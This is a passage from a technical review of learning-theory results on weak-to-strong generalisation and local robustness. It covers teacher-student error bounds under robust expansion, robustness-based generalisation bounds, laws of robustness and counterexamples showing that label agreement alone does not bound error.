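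A perfect student would get the same bound. It would disagree with the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong, on 10% of covered inputs. The basic bound counts each of those corrections as a possible sign of a mistake in T. A tighter version of the theorem removes part of this penalty.

### A limit on η

Raising η shrinks the first term of the bound, since ρ_T ≤ γ/η, but it also allows more deletions, which weakens the robust expansion and eventually eliminates it.

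Suppose the neighbours of U in the target region A receive at most a fraction η of the edge weight at U. Let V contain all the neighbours of U outside A. Then V carries at least 1 − η of the edge weight, so it qualifies in the definition of size_η, and P(V | A) = 0. Therefore

size_η(U, A) = 0,

and robust expansion fails for every c > 0, unless U is small enough to be exempt. For the theorem to apply, η must be smaller than the share of edge weight that each non-exempt mistake set sends to A.

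The words-only student from the film-review experiment shows why the restriction is necessary. It copies the rule on covered reviews and labels every uncovered review negative. An uncovered positive review therefore gets the same label as all its paraphrases except those the rule labels positive. If those paraphrases account for at most η of the edge weight at every such review, the student is η-robust on all of T. It also matches the teacher perfectly, so ρ_T = 0 and d = 0. Yet it is wrong on every uncovered positive review, and its only disagreements there are with the neighbours whose labels would have revealed the mistake.

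This limit could be severe in the film data, where the rule covers 6% of reviews. If paraphrases of uncovered reviews contained the two words about as often as reviews in general do, η would have to be below roughly 0.06. Keeping ρ_T at 0.05 through the Markov lemma would then require an average disagreement rate below 0.003, instead of the 0.01 in the worked example. The limit would be looser if neighbourhoods linked uncovered reviews to covered ones more often.

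Staying just below the limit isn't enough either. Suppose A receives a share s of the edge weight at U, with s greater than η, spread over U's neighbours in A in proportion to their probability. Deleting a fraction η of the total weight then removes a fraction η/s of those neighbours, so

size_η(U, A) = (1 − η/s) · P(N(U) | A).

When η = 0.2 and s = 0.25, only a fifth of the ordinary neighbourhood remains, so a robust c of 0.8 is a much stronger assumption than an ordinary c of 0.8.

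The final version of the paper, which Lang and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2024, keeps the same definition. V still includes inputs outside A, so the restriction still applies. One could avoid it by requiring f to agree with most of each input's neighbours in A specifically. The same proof would work, but that condition on the student differs from η-robustness, and checking it would require knowing which teacher labels are correct.

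### Correcting the teacher's mistakes

On covered inputs, the student has to correct the teacher's errors. Theorem B.1 handles this case using expansion in another direction, from S_good to S_bad. Let V now be the set of inputs in S_good where f is correct and η-robust. If such sets satisfy robust expansion in this direction, good edges connect V to a sizeable part of S_bad. The student gives the inputs there the same label as their neighbours in V. That label is the true one, so the student corrects the teacher on those inputs.

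Write e for the student's error on S and κ for the share of S that the teacher mislabels and the student gets right. The student is still wrong on α − κ of S, where the teacher is wrong too, and perhaps on part of S_good. All its mistakes in S_good are disagreements with a correct teacher. The corrections account for κ of the disagreements, so those mistakes take up at most d − κ. Adding the two parts gives

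e ≤ d + α − 2κ.

Each correction counts twice because it removes an inherited mistake and also accounts for a disagreement that might otherwise have been a new mistake. When κ = 0, the bound is d + α, which holds for any student but is never lower than the teacher's own error.

Expansion provides a minimum for κ. The student is both correct and η-robust on at least 1 − e − ρ_S of S. After adjusting for the part of this set that lies in S_bad, one gets

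κ ≥ c′α(1 − e − ρ_S), with c′ = c / (1 − α + cα).

Putting this into the previous inequality and solving for e gives Theorem B.1:

e ≤ ( d − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′α · ρ_S ) / (1 − 2c′α).

The first term in the numerator is the disagreement with the teacher. The second is the credit for corrections, which becomes positive once c′ is above 1/2. The third reduces this credit because labels need not spread from non-robust inputs. The denominator appears because a student with more mistakes has fewer correct inputs from which corrections can spread.

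The theorem also requires that inputs where f disagrees with the teacher or is not η-robust make up at most 1 − q − α of S. This ensures that V is larger than q and so must expand.

Take α = 0.1, d = 0.1, c = 0.8 and ρ_S = 0.05 again. Then c′ ≈ 0.816 and the bound is about 0.054, so the student makes little more than half as many mistakes as its teacher. In general, the bound is below α when

d < 2c′α(1 − α − ρ_S),

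which is about 0.139 here. A student that disagreed with the teacher on 15% of covered inputs might still be more accurate than the teacher, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

Lang and colleagues also give a simpler form, e ≤ 2αρ_S/(1 − 2α) + d + α(1 − 3c/2), which holds under somewhat stricter conditions. In the example, this bound is 0.093, only just below the teacher's error.

Disagreement between student and teacher can also be too low. In the example, the bound is negative for d below about 0.055, so no student can meet all the assumptions at once. A student that is robust and mostly right has to correct some of the teacher's mistakes, and it disagrees with the teacher wherever it does so.

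Lang and colleagues add a related result in the final version of the paper. If the student class contains an exact copy of the teacher, the expansion condition behind the correction bound fails at η = 0. The copy is right on S_good and wrong on S_bad, so its label changes along every edge between them. Any input in S_good at which the copy is robust therefore has no neighbours in S_bad, and a set of such inputs cannot expand. The argument requires the copy to be robust on more than a share q of S_good, since smaller sets are exempt from the expansion condition. A copy that is robust on fewer inputs gets no useful guarantee anyway, because the theorem limits the share of non-robust inputs.

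Choosing a student model therefore involves a trade-off. A more flexible class can fit the teacher's labels better and so lower d, but it may also contain classifiers whose robust sets expand poorly, which lowers c. Lang and colleagues point out that this trade-off fits experiments in which the best class depends on the task. Coverage also has an indirect effect, because labelling more inputs gives each uncovered input more covered neighbours, but the additional teacher labels may be worse and raise α.

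### A tighter bound for uncovered inputs

Theorem B.2 improves the basic bound on T by accounting for the student's corrections. It assumes that robust mistake sets in T expand to S_good with constant c₁, as before, and that robust correct sets in T expand to S_bad with constant c₂.

Let U be the robust mistakes in T and V the robust correct inputs there. Good edges from U lead to inputs in S_good where the student disagrees with a correct teacher. Good edges from V lead to inputs in S_bad where the student is right and the teacher wrong, so it disagrees there as well. The two groups do not overlap. If both U and V are larger than q, then

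d ≥ c₁(1 − α) · P(U | T) + c₂α · P(V | T).

The second term accounts for disagreements that result from correct answers, leaving fewer that could come from mistakes. Since U and V together make up 1 − ρ_T of T, one can eliminate V and solve for U. The result is

error on T ≤ (1 + α/(c_min/c_max − 2α)) · ρ_T + max( q, (d − c₂α) / (c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α) ),

where c_min and c_max are the smaller and larger of c₁ and c₂. The preprint prints the probability of the robust set in place of ρ_T, but the proof shows that the non-robust share is meant.

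The factor on ρ_T is larger than in the basic bound because non-robust inputs may hide mistakes and also reduce the number of expected corrections. It makes sense only if c_min/c_max exceeds 2α. In return, the numerator of the second term falls from d to d − c₂α, the disagreement left over after the expected corrections. With c₁ = c₂ = 0.8 and the other numbers as before, the bound is

1.125 × 0.05 + (0.1 − 0.08)/0.64 ≈ 0.056 + 0.031 ≈ 0.09,

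less than half of the 0.19 from the basic bound.

The theorem also requires d + ρ_T < c₁(1 − q − α). Without this condition, the student could be wrong on nearly all of T. The set V would then be too small for expansion to apply, so corrections would not be guaranteed. The condition rules this out because so many robust mistakes would make the student disagree with the teacher more than d allows.

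### Independent views as the ideal case

These theorems reduce to Blum and Mitchell's co-training result in the ideal case where the teacher sees only one view of each input, the student sees only the other, and the views are independent given the true label.

To fit this into the graph, Lang and colleagues call two inputs neighbours if they have the same student view. The student cannot tell such inputs apart, so its disagreement rate is 0 everywhere. By independence, the student's mistakes make up the same share of T, S_good and S_bad. Every mistake set therefore reaches exactly its own share of the other regions, which means that c = 1 and q = 0. Both B.1 and B.2 then become

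error ≤ (d − α)/(1 − 2α).

With two labels, this is an equality. The student and teacher disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If the student is wrong with probability e, independently of the teacher, then d = e(1 − α) + (1 − e)α = α + e(1 − 2α), and solving for e gives the formula. Disagreement cannot fall below α here, and a student whose disagreement rate is α makes no mistakes.

The table compares the bounds for α = 0.1 and three levels of disagreement. All values are percentages. The rows for the three newer theorems use c = 0.8, a non-robust share of 5% and a small q.

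| Bound | Inputs | d = 10 | d = 15 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion (d + α) | Covered | 20.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| Theorem B.1 | Covered | 5.4 | 11.3 | 17.3 |
| Theorem B.3 | Uncovered | 18.9 | 25.8 | 32.8 |
| Theorem B.2 | Uncovered | 8.8 | 16.6 | 24.4 |
| Independent views | Both | 0.0 | 6.3 | 12.5 |

Each additional percentage point of disagreement between the student and the teacher raises every bound except the first by more than one point. A student that fits the teacher loosely is therefore soon no longer guaranteed to be better than the teacher, even with independent views.

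### Worst-case consistency

Wei and colleagues proved a correction result four years earlier, using expansion within a single class. Their definition requires every set V that contains at most a fraction a of a class to have a neighbourhood with at least c times V's probability, up to the whole class, where c > 1. In the newer theorems, c compares shares of two different regions, so the two constants are on different scales. For example, if α = 0.1, a set that makes up 10% of S_bad has probability 0.01 within S. With c = 0.8, its neighbours make up at least 8% of S_good, so their probability is at least 0.072, or 7.2 times that of the set.

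As Lang and colleagues restate the theorem, it requires c > 3 and a teacher that mislabels less than a third of every class. The student has to minimise a weighted sum of its disagreement with the teacher and its inconsistency, which is the share of inputs with even one neighbour that gets a different label. Its error is then at most

2/(c − 1) · (teacher's error) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ,

where μ is the share of inputs that have a neighbour with a different true label. At c = 3 the first factor is 1, so the theorem promises an improvement only above that value. With c = 5, a teacher error of 10% and μ = 0.01, the bound is 7.5%.

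Ordinary students rarely meet this worst-case standard, because inconsistency reaches 100% if each image has even one adversarial example near it. The weights in the training objective also depend on the expansion c, so whoever trains the student has to know c in advance.

Low coverage is a further obstacle. The theorem applies to a teacher that abstains only if abstentions count as mistakes, so the teacher must cover more than two thirds of each class, and the two-word rule covers 6% of reviews. An older bound by Fu and colleagues allows low coverage, but Lang and colleagues show that, in a simplified version of the film example, it counts every uncovered input as an error. At 6% coverage and α = 0.1, it guarantees only that the error is at most about 96%.

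Lang and colleagues also extend this older approach to η-robust students. Their version gives

e ≤ 2(qα + ρ_S) + d − α,

and requires mistakes on S_bad to expand to S_good with c > α/(1 − α). It multiplies the non-robust share by 2, compared with about 0.2 in Theorem B.1 for the worked example. With q = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, its bound is 12%, worse than the teacher's error, while B.1 gives 5.4%. With independent views and q = 0, it applies only to students whose disagreement is exactly α, the lowest possible value. No finite training sample can guarantee such a student.

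Wei and colleagues also prove a result about consistency alone, without a teacher. Suppose that all sets of up to half a class expand with some c > 1, that few neighbours have different true labels, and that the classifier uses every label often enough. If the classifier is also consistent on nearly all inputs, its groups closely match the true classes. This is because a classifier that splits a class into two parts has to change its label at the border between them. By expansion, the smaller part has many neighbours across that border, so a consistent classifier can split off only a small part. However, consistency does not determine which name belongs to which group. A classifier that swaps "positive" and "negative" throughout is just as consistent, so ruling it out requires at least some correct labels.

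### A version with uncertain labels

*DC-W2S* extends the correction theorem to models that judge single steps in a chain of biological reasoning. The teacher is a majority vote of several automatic judges. Each step z has a reliability p(z), the probability that its teacher label is correct, which replaces the division into S_good and S_bad. A step with p(z) = 0.8 counts as 0.8 good and 0.2 bad. Adding these amounts over a set of steps, weighted by how likely each step is to occur, gives the set's good mass and bad mass. The total bad mass is α.

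The paper's expansion condition requires that, for any large enough set of η-robust steps, the bad mass of the set's neighbours is at least c times the good mass of the set. Under this condition, the paper's bound has exactly the form of Theorem B.1. The bound also assumes that p(z) is calibrated, so that among steps with p(z) = 0.8, for example, 80% of the teacher labels are correct. If p(z) is off by δ on average, the bound grows by an amount of order δ/(1 − 2c′α).

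Calibration is hard to check without expert labels, and the paper derives its reliability weights from agreement among the judges. One score is 1 minus the variance of the judges' votes on a step, and another averages this score over the step's 20 nearest neighbours. An evenly split vote has a variance of 0.25 and scores 0.75, so the raw score is not a probability of being correct. Judges that share a blind spot can also agree on a wrong label, which gives a score of 1.

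The maximum possible value of c is lower here than in Theorem B.1 because c compares the masses directly and the total bad mass is only α. If f is robust everywhere, c can be at most α/(1 − α), or about 0.11 for α = 0.1. The bound then guarantees that the student improves on the teacher only if the two disagree on less than about 2.2% of steps. Such a student can correct at most about 2.2 of the teacher's 10 percentage points of error.

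A more serious problem is that the condition counts all neighbours of a robust set, including those with which f disagrees. The following example meets every stated assumption, including the paper's requirement that a robust step share its true label with all its neighbours:

- The neighbours of a step are all the steps with the same true label, and the teacher mislabels 10% of them.
- The student copies the teacher, and η = 0.1. It is η-robust at every correctly labelled step, because it disagrees with only 10% of that step's neighbours. It is not η-robust at the mislabelled steps.
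- The reliability is 1 for correct teacher labels and 0 for wrong ones, which is perfectly calibrated.

The neighbours of any robust set include all the mislabelled steps of the same kind, so the expansion condition holds with c = 1/9. With d = 0 and a non-robust share of 0.1, the student's error should be at most 8% under the bound, but it is actually 10% because the student copies the teacher.

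The theorem as stated in the paper's main text is therefore too strong for η > 0. Robust expansion, as Lang and colleagues define it, excludes the example because the mislabelled steps receive exactly a fraction η of the edge weight and size_η is zero. Setting η = 0 also excludes it, because the copy is then not robust at any step.

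## Proofs that local robustness narrows the gap between training and test error

The bounds on a student's error apply to the whole distribution of inputs, so they do not show how well performance on a training sample carries over to new inputs, which is uncertain even when every training label is correct. A locally robust classifier behaves similarly throughout a region, so it should do about as well on new inputs there as it did on the training inputs. The theorems that make this idea precise measure robustness by the change in loss between nearby inputs, by the distance to the decision boundary, or by label disagreement. A low neighbour disagreement rate r(f, x) meets the conditions of only some of these theorems.

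### Dividing the examples into cells

The basic result comes from Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*. They divide the set of all possible labelled examples into K cells before looking at the training data. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if the classifier's loss changes by at most ε between any training example and any other possible example in the same cell. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and let n be the number of independent training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

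|test error − training error| ≤ ε + √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The proof compares the two errors cell by cell. Within a cell, the loss on new examples may differ from the loss on training examples, which adds at most ε to the gap. The share of training examples in a cell may also differ from the cell's probability, and the square-root term bounds the total effect of these differences. That term grows with K because K cells can be combined in 2^K ways, and the sample has to represent every combination well.

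With this loss and a fixed classifier, the change is always 0 or 1, so only ε = 0 is useful. Suppose each cell holds examples with the same true label and similar inputs. If the classifier gives every input in a cell the same label, it is either right on all of them or wrong on all of them, so ε = 0. Xu and Mannor's pseudo-robustness covers the case where this fails for a share β of the training examples, and adds only β to the bound.

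The theorem limits the gap between training and test error, but not the size of either error. A classifier that labels every film review "negative" has ε = 0 with two cells, one for each true label. With 60,000 training reviews and δ = 0.05, its test error is within 1.2 percentage points of its training error, but both are about 50% if half the reviews are positive.

For less trivial classifiers, K grows quickly with the number of dimensions, d. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, with two possible labels, and the classifier gives a training input the same label if each coordinate changes by at most 0.1. Dividing each coordinate into ten equal intervals gives 10^d regions, and separating the two labels doubles this to K = 2 × 10^d. The table uses ε = 0 and δ = 0.05.

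| Dimensions | Cells K | Bound on the gap at n = 60,000 (percentage points) | Examples needed for a bound of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.4 | 3,400 |
| 2 | 200 | 6.9 | 28,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 21.5 | 280,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 68.0 | 2.8 million |
| 5 | 200,000 | 215 | 28 million |

The gap between training and test error cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so the bound rules nothing out in five dimensions. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, and even splitting each pixel's range in half gives about 10^236 regions.

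If the neighbours of x are the inputs in its cell, a bound r(f, x) ≤ η meets Xu and Mannor's condition only at η = 0, because with two labels a single disagreement inside a cell changes the loss by 1. Disagreements with probability zero also break the condition, but they do not affect the test error. The loss can vary little within a cell even when the disagreement rate is high. For example, a perfect classifier has zero loss everywhere, so it satisfies the condition with K = 1 and ε = 0 even though r(f, x) can reach 0.5 at its boundary.

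Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalises in the limit of large samples exactly when it is "weakly robust", meaning that its average loss on nearly all fresh samples is not much higher than its training loss. This condition is close to the definition of generalisation itself, so the equivalence is of little help in checking a particular classifier.

### Counting only the occupied cells

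Xu and Mannor left the dependence on K as an open problem. One published improvement turned out to be wrong, and a later lower bound showed that some distributions really do require the √K. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, got around the lower bound by using the training data. If the training examples fall into m of the K cells, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

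test error ≤ training error + ε + (√2 + 1) √( m ln(2K/δ) / n ) + 2m ln(2K/δ) / n.

The bound on the gap now depends on the total number of cells only through its logarithm. In the five-dimensional example, it falls from 215 points to 66 if the data occupy 200 cells, and to 19 if they occupy 20. Kawaguchi and colleagues expect real data to concentrate in few cells. They prove that if the cell probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, decay exponentially, m grows only like ln n.

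The new bound can be larger than the original. In two dimensions with all 200 cells occupied, it is 48 points, against 6.9 for the original. The logarithm of K still grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Dividing each MNIST pixel's range into ten intervals and separating the ten digits gives a K of 10^785. The images occupy at least ten cells, one for each digit, and even with only ten the bound is 193 points. A useful bound requires far fewer cells. One way to reduce the number is to first map the images to a short list of features, which the theorem allows if the mapping is fixed in advance.

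This theorem keeps Xu and Mannor's definition of robustness, so a positive bound on r(f, x) is still not enough to satisfy it. The theorem improves only the sampling term.

### Averaging instead of taking the worst cell

ε equals 1 if even one cell contains both a correct and an incorrect prediction. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) shows that this happens even to the best possible classifier when classes overlap, meaning that inputs arbitrarily close together can have different labels. At least one cell will contain both kinds of prediction, however finely one divides the overlapping region. The earlier bounds then exceed 100% for any sample size, although the classifier's true error may be tiny.

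Than and colleagues replace the single ε in three ways, and each gives a bound at least as tight as the one before:

- they take the worst change in loss within each cell, and average it over cells in proportion to their training examples;
- they average the change in loss within each cell as well;
- they drop the training error and use each cell's own average loss on new examples.

They computed the bounds for 20 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with 10,000 cells built around randomly chosen validation images. The table shows three of the classifiers. All figures are percentages, and each bound holds with 99% confidence.

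| Classifier | Test error | Single ε | Worst change per cell | Average change per cell | Average loss per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 30.2 | 152.7 | 152.7 | 91.7 | 62.5 |
| ResNet50 V2 | 19.1 | 137.9 | 137.7 | 63.3 | 49.1 |
| Swin Transformer B V2 | 15.9 | 134.5 | 134.2 | 55.1 | 44.4 |

Averaging over cells alone barely reduces the robustness term. A cell holds about 128 training images on average, and nearly every cell contains both a success and a failure, so the worst change is 1 in almost all of them. Averaging within cells lowers the term for ResNet18 from 1.00 to 0.39. Lang and colleagues relaxed adversarial robustness to an average for a similar reason.

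These bounds are below 100%, but they have little practical use on ImageNet. Than and colleagues estimated the terms with 50,000 labelled validation images. The error rate on those images alone puts ResNet18's true error below about 31% with 99% confidence, compared with 62.5% for the tightest bound. The comparison does show which notion of robustness can give a meaningful guarantee. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) extends the approach with a term for how the data's probability is distributed over the cells.

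The bound that averages the change in loss within cells is the one that r(f, x) can satisfy. Two examples in the same cell have the same loss if the classifier gives them the same label and their true labels also match. The average change in loss is therefore at most γ_f + γ_y. Here γ_f is the average of r(f, x) over the training inputs, with the rest of the cell as neighbours, and γ_y is the same average for the true labels. This gives

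test error ≤ training error + γ_f + γ_y + sampling term.

If the training error is 2%, γ_f is 3% and γ_y is 1%, the test error is at most 6% plus the sampling term. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate γ_f, but estimating the change in loss requires labelled ones. γ_f can also be bounded by the share of training inputs that are robust. If 95% of training inputs are η-robust at η = 0.05, then γ_f is below 10%.

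This use of r(f, x) requires cells small enough to keep γ_y low but few enough to keep the sampling term low. If one could find cells with γ_y = 0, there would be less need for a trained classifier, because giving each input the label of any training example in its cell would cause errors only in cells without training examples.

The neighbourhood N(x) also has to be the cell containing x. Suppose inputs are uniform in d dimensions, the cells have width 0.1, and N(x) is the set of inputs within 0.1 of x in every coordinate. Away from the edges of the input space, the cell then takes up a fraction 2^−d of N(x). In five dimensions this is 1/32, so if the disagreement rate over N(x) is 1%, the rate within the cell could be as high as 32%.

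### The law of robustness

The bounds above ask how well a robust classifier generalises. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how large a model must be to fit noisy data and remain robust. They study functions with numerical outputs, and measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Their law states that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise level, then L is at least of order

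√( nd / p ),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how far below the noise level the fit goes. With p close to n, which is enough to fit the data, L must be of order √d. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters.

The law assumes isoperimetry, which means that any function that changes slowly is nearly constant over most of the distribution. For an L-Lipschitz function f and a random input x, the probability that f(x) is more than t away from its mean is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c depends on the distribution. The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere has this property.

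To see why the law holds, suppose the labels are random, either −1 or 1. A fixed function with a small L cannot take both values often, so one of them has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit n examples with plenty of both labels, the function must take the rare value many times, which happens with probability about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p bounded parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

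Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. If the digits have an effective dimension of 15 to 150, it predicts that a robust model needs one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves versions of the law for less concentrated distributions, mixtures, models with several outputs, and samples from a Markov chain. It also gives explicit constants, which Peter did not try to optimise. With these constants, the law guarantees L above 1 for a model with p = n only when there are about a million dimensions or more, even if c = 1 and the model fits completely random labels perfectly. The law is therefore better evidence about how size and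 smoothness scale than about the size a particular network needs. Size is also not enough to make every model robust, and Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which random features models stay non-robust however many parameters they have.

A bound on r(f, x) does not bound L, because multiplying a classifier's scores by 100 multiplies L by 100 but leaves every label, and therefore r(f, x), unchanged.

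### Class stability

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with a quantity that depends only on labels. The margin of f at x is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. The class stability S(f) is the average margin over random inputs. For the perfect classifier on [0, 1] with its boundary at 0.5, the margin is |x − 0.5| and S(f) = 0.25.

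Their theorem bounds the Rademacher complexity of a set of classifiers, which measures how well its members can fit random labels. A set that cannot fit random labels cannot fit its training data much better than new data. Suppose that the set is finite, the logarithm of its size is p ≥ n, every member has a class stability above S, and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Under mild conditions on the shape of the regions, the complexity is at most a constant times the largest of

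1/√n,  (√c/S) √( p/(nd) )  and  2 exp(−dS²/(8c)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error of every classifier in the set exceeds its training error by at most this complexity plus √(2 ln(2/δ)/n). In the middle term, doubling the stability offsets a fourfold increase in parameters, since p acts roughly as a parameter count.

The law for classifiers follows from this bound. Suppose even the best classifier in the set has some true error, for example because of noisy labels. A classifier whose training error is clearly below that level must be overfitting. The bound rules this out for stable classifiers unless p is large, so such a classifier's S(f) is at most of order √(p/(nd)) or 1/√d, whichever is larger. At p = n the limit is of order 1/√d, and keeping S(f) constant as d grows requires p of order nd, which is about 47 million for MNIST. Without the conditions on shape, von Berg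 and colleagues prove only the weaker limit p/(n√d), which Peter quotes. Under this limit, constant S(f) requires p of order n√d, or about 1.7 million for MNIST.

Under isoperimetry, a classifier with high stability must give nearly all inputs the same label. The signed distance is the margin with a plus sign where f outputs "positive" and a minus sign where it outputs "negative". It changes slowly, so it stays within about √(c/d) of its mean for most inputs. If S(f) is much larger than √(c/d), the sign must therefore be the same nearly everywhere. The rarer label then has a probability of at most 2 exp(−dS²/(8c)), which is reflected in the third term of the bound.

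A stable classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new inputs. On a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, random inputs lie about 1.4 apart. Consider a classifier that labels every input within 0.5 of a negative training input "negative" and everything else "positive". It makes no training errors and has a class stability of about 0.9, but it labels almost every new input "positive". Storing the training inputs takes about nd numbers, so this classifier has the size the law requires. The example does not contradict the theorem, which gives no useful limit on the gap between training and test error at that size. The problem is less severe when each label has its own cluster of inputs, because a boundary can then pass through the empty space between clusters. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to such mixtures.

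A positive bound on r(f, x) does not meet this theorem's condition either. A margin above ρ at x implies r(f, x) = 0 when the neighbours lie within ρ. The converse is false because a single input with a different label very close to x makes the margin tiny, and the network that Robey and colleagues trained had such inputs near most images.

For infinite sets of classifiers, von Berg and colleagues need a stronger measure, because a tiny change in the parameters can flip labels wherever scores are near zero. They divide the score's average size by its Lipschitz constant. The result is never larger than S(f), and r(f, x) does not control it.

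Their experiments used fully connected networks with widths from 128 to 2,048 and convolutional networks, all trained to at least 99% training accuracy. Estimated class stability rose with width on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, it followed the same trend as test accuracy, while weight norms did not. Stability and network size changed together, so these comparisons cannot separate their effects. The estimates may also overstate the margin, because they come from attacks that can miss the nearest input with a different label.

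### From the law of robustness to error under attack

Bubeck and Sellke's law concerns training error, and they called its connection to test error under attack a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a partial answer for squared loss. Let σ² be the noise level, R the ordinary training loss, and ρ the distance an attacker may move an input. An L-Lipschitz function's output changes by at most Lρ under attack, so its training loss under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². Its test loss under attack is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise. Therefore

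test loss under attack − training loss under attack ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. A smooth function that overfits therefore looks much more robust on its training data than on new data. Once Lρ reaches 0.3, the inequality no longer guarantees a gap.

More and colleagues combine this with an upper limit on the gap for Lipschitz functions, and conclude that L must grow at least like n^(1/d). Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, had already found this rate without considering attacks. This growth is very slow in high dimensions. For n = 60,000, n^(1/d) is 3.0 when d = 10 and 1.01 when d = 784.

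For functions with a small loss under attack, More and colleagues get a different bound, which depends on ρ. As n grows with ρ fixed, the bound levels off at (σ − √R)/ρ, where R is the highest training loss allowed, or at 0.3/ρ in the example. They interpret this as a change in the order of L. But these functions also belong to the larger set, so the n^(1/d) rate still applies to them, and only the new bound levels off.

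These results use the worst change in a numerical loss, which r(f, x) does not limit. Label disagreement does control an averaged version of error under attack, which Viallard and colleagues study in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021). This averaged risk is the probability that a randomly perturbed input gets the wrong label. If perturbations keep the true label, the averaged risk differs from the ordinary error by at most γ, the average of r(f, x) for those perturbations. For example, if the ordinary error is 5% and γ is 2%, the averaged risk is at most 7%.

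### Smoothed majority votes

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, prove a theorem that both bounds the test error of a majority-vote classifier and certifies its robustness to attack. Their classifier extends randomised smoothing by adding noise to the network's weights as well as to the input, so each vote comes from a slightly different network.

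The bound on the network's test error has two parts. The first is the training error measured with a margin, which also counts correct answers whose score is too close to the next highest. The second shrinks as the sample grows and depends on the sizes of the weight matrices, including their spectral norms (the most that each matrix can stretch a vector). The bound follows the PAC-Bayes approach, which limits the gap between training and test error by how far training moves the distribution over networks from one chosen in advance.

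The same bound holds when an attacker may move each input x within its own radius. If a is the share of votes for the winning label, b the share for the runner-up, and σ now the standard deviation of the noise, the radius is

√( −2σ² ln(1 − (√a − √b)²) ).

An attack within this radius cannot change the vote, so it causes no additional errors. With two labels, σ = 0.5 and 10% of votes against the winner, the radius is about 0.51. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 0.64 for the same values, although their votes come from a single network. When the vote is nearly even, the radius is close to zero, so a low error bound does not mean that every correct answer withstands an attack large enough to matter.

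Label disagreement determines the radius but not the bound on the gap, which depends on the weights and the sample size. The radius depends on the share of votes that differ from the winning label when both the weights and the input vary. Measuring r(f, x) for one fixed network misses the variation in weights.

The theorem suggests that smaller spectral norms should narrow the gap between training and test error and enlarge the protected radius. Jin and colleagues tested this with a training penalty that reduces the norms. The penalty modestly increased the radius on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet while keeping accuracy high, and added at most 3.3% to training time in their measurements.

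## Counterexamples: robust classifiers that are wrong and correct classifiers that are not robust

Every error bound so far combines low disagreement with another condition, such as a good fit to a teacher's labels or low error on correctly labelled training data. Counterexamples show why agreement among neighbours alone is not enough to bound the error, and what further information would rule each one out.

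### Renaming the labels

Take any classifier f and rename its labels by a permutation π, which never gives two labels the same new name. The renamed classifier gives two inputs different labels exactly when f does, so

r(π(f), x) = r(f, x)

at every input and for any choice of neighbourhood. The robust sets and the average disagreement γ are also the same. With two labels, the only possible change is to swap them, which turns an error of e into 1 − e. For example, a film-review classifier that is right 95% of the time has the same disagreement rate at every review as its opposite, which is right 5% of the time.

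Any formula that estimates accuracy from disagreement rates alone gives both classifiers the same estimate, so it is off by at least 45 percentage points for one of them. Adding more labels does not fix this. With k labels, f's label at each input becomes the true one in 1/k of the renamings, so the accuracy averaged over all renamings is 1/k.

A handful of correct labels is enough to tell a good classifier from its opposite. On five random reviews, the 95% classifier gets the majority wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Without such a check, extra robustness can do harm. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that when accuracy is below one half, more robustness means lower accuracy on perturbed inputs. Let A be the accuracy and s the probability that a perturbation leaves the classifier's label unchanged. Suppose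 there are two labels, perturbations don't change the true label, and right and wrong labels are equally likely to survive. The accuracy on perturbed inputs is then As + (1 − A)(1 − s). At A = 0.3, raising s from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers this accuracy from 0.46 to 0.34, because fewer wrong labels flip to correct ones.

### The constant classifier

In the [0, 1] example, where the true label changes at 0.5 and neighbours lie within 0.1 of each other, the perfect classifier has an average disagreement of 0.05. A classifier that labels everything "negative" has an average disagreement of 0 and an error of 0.5. Training only to minimise disagreement would therefore select the constant classifier over the perfect one.

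A classifier can also use both labels and put the boundary in the wrong place. If f labels every input above 0.3 "positive", its error is 0.2 but its average disagreement is still 0.05. The average disagreement is the same for any boundary between 0.2 and 0.8, because it depends on how many inputs lie near f's own boundary, not on where the true one is.

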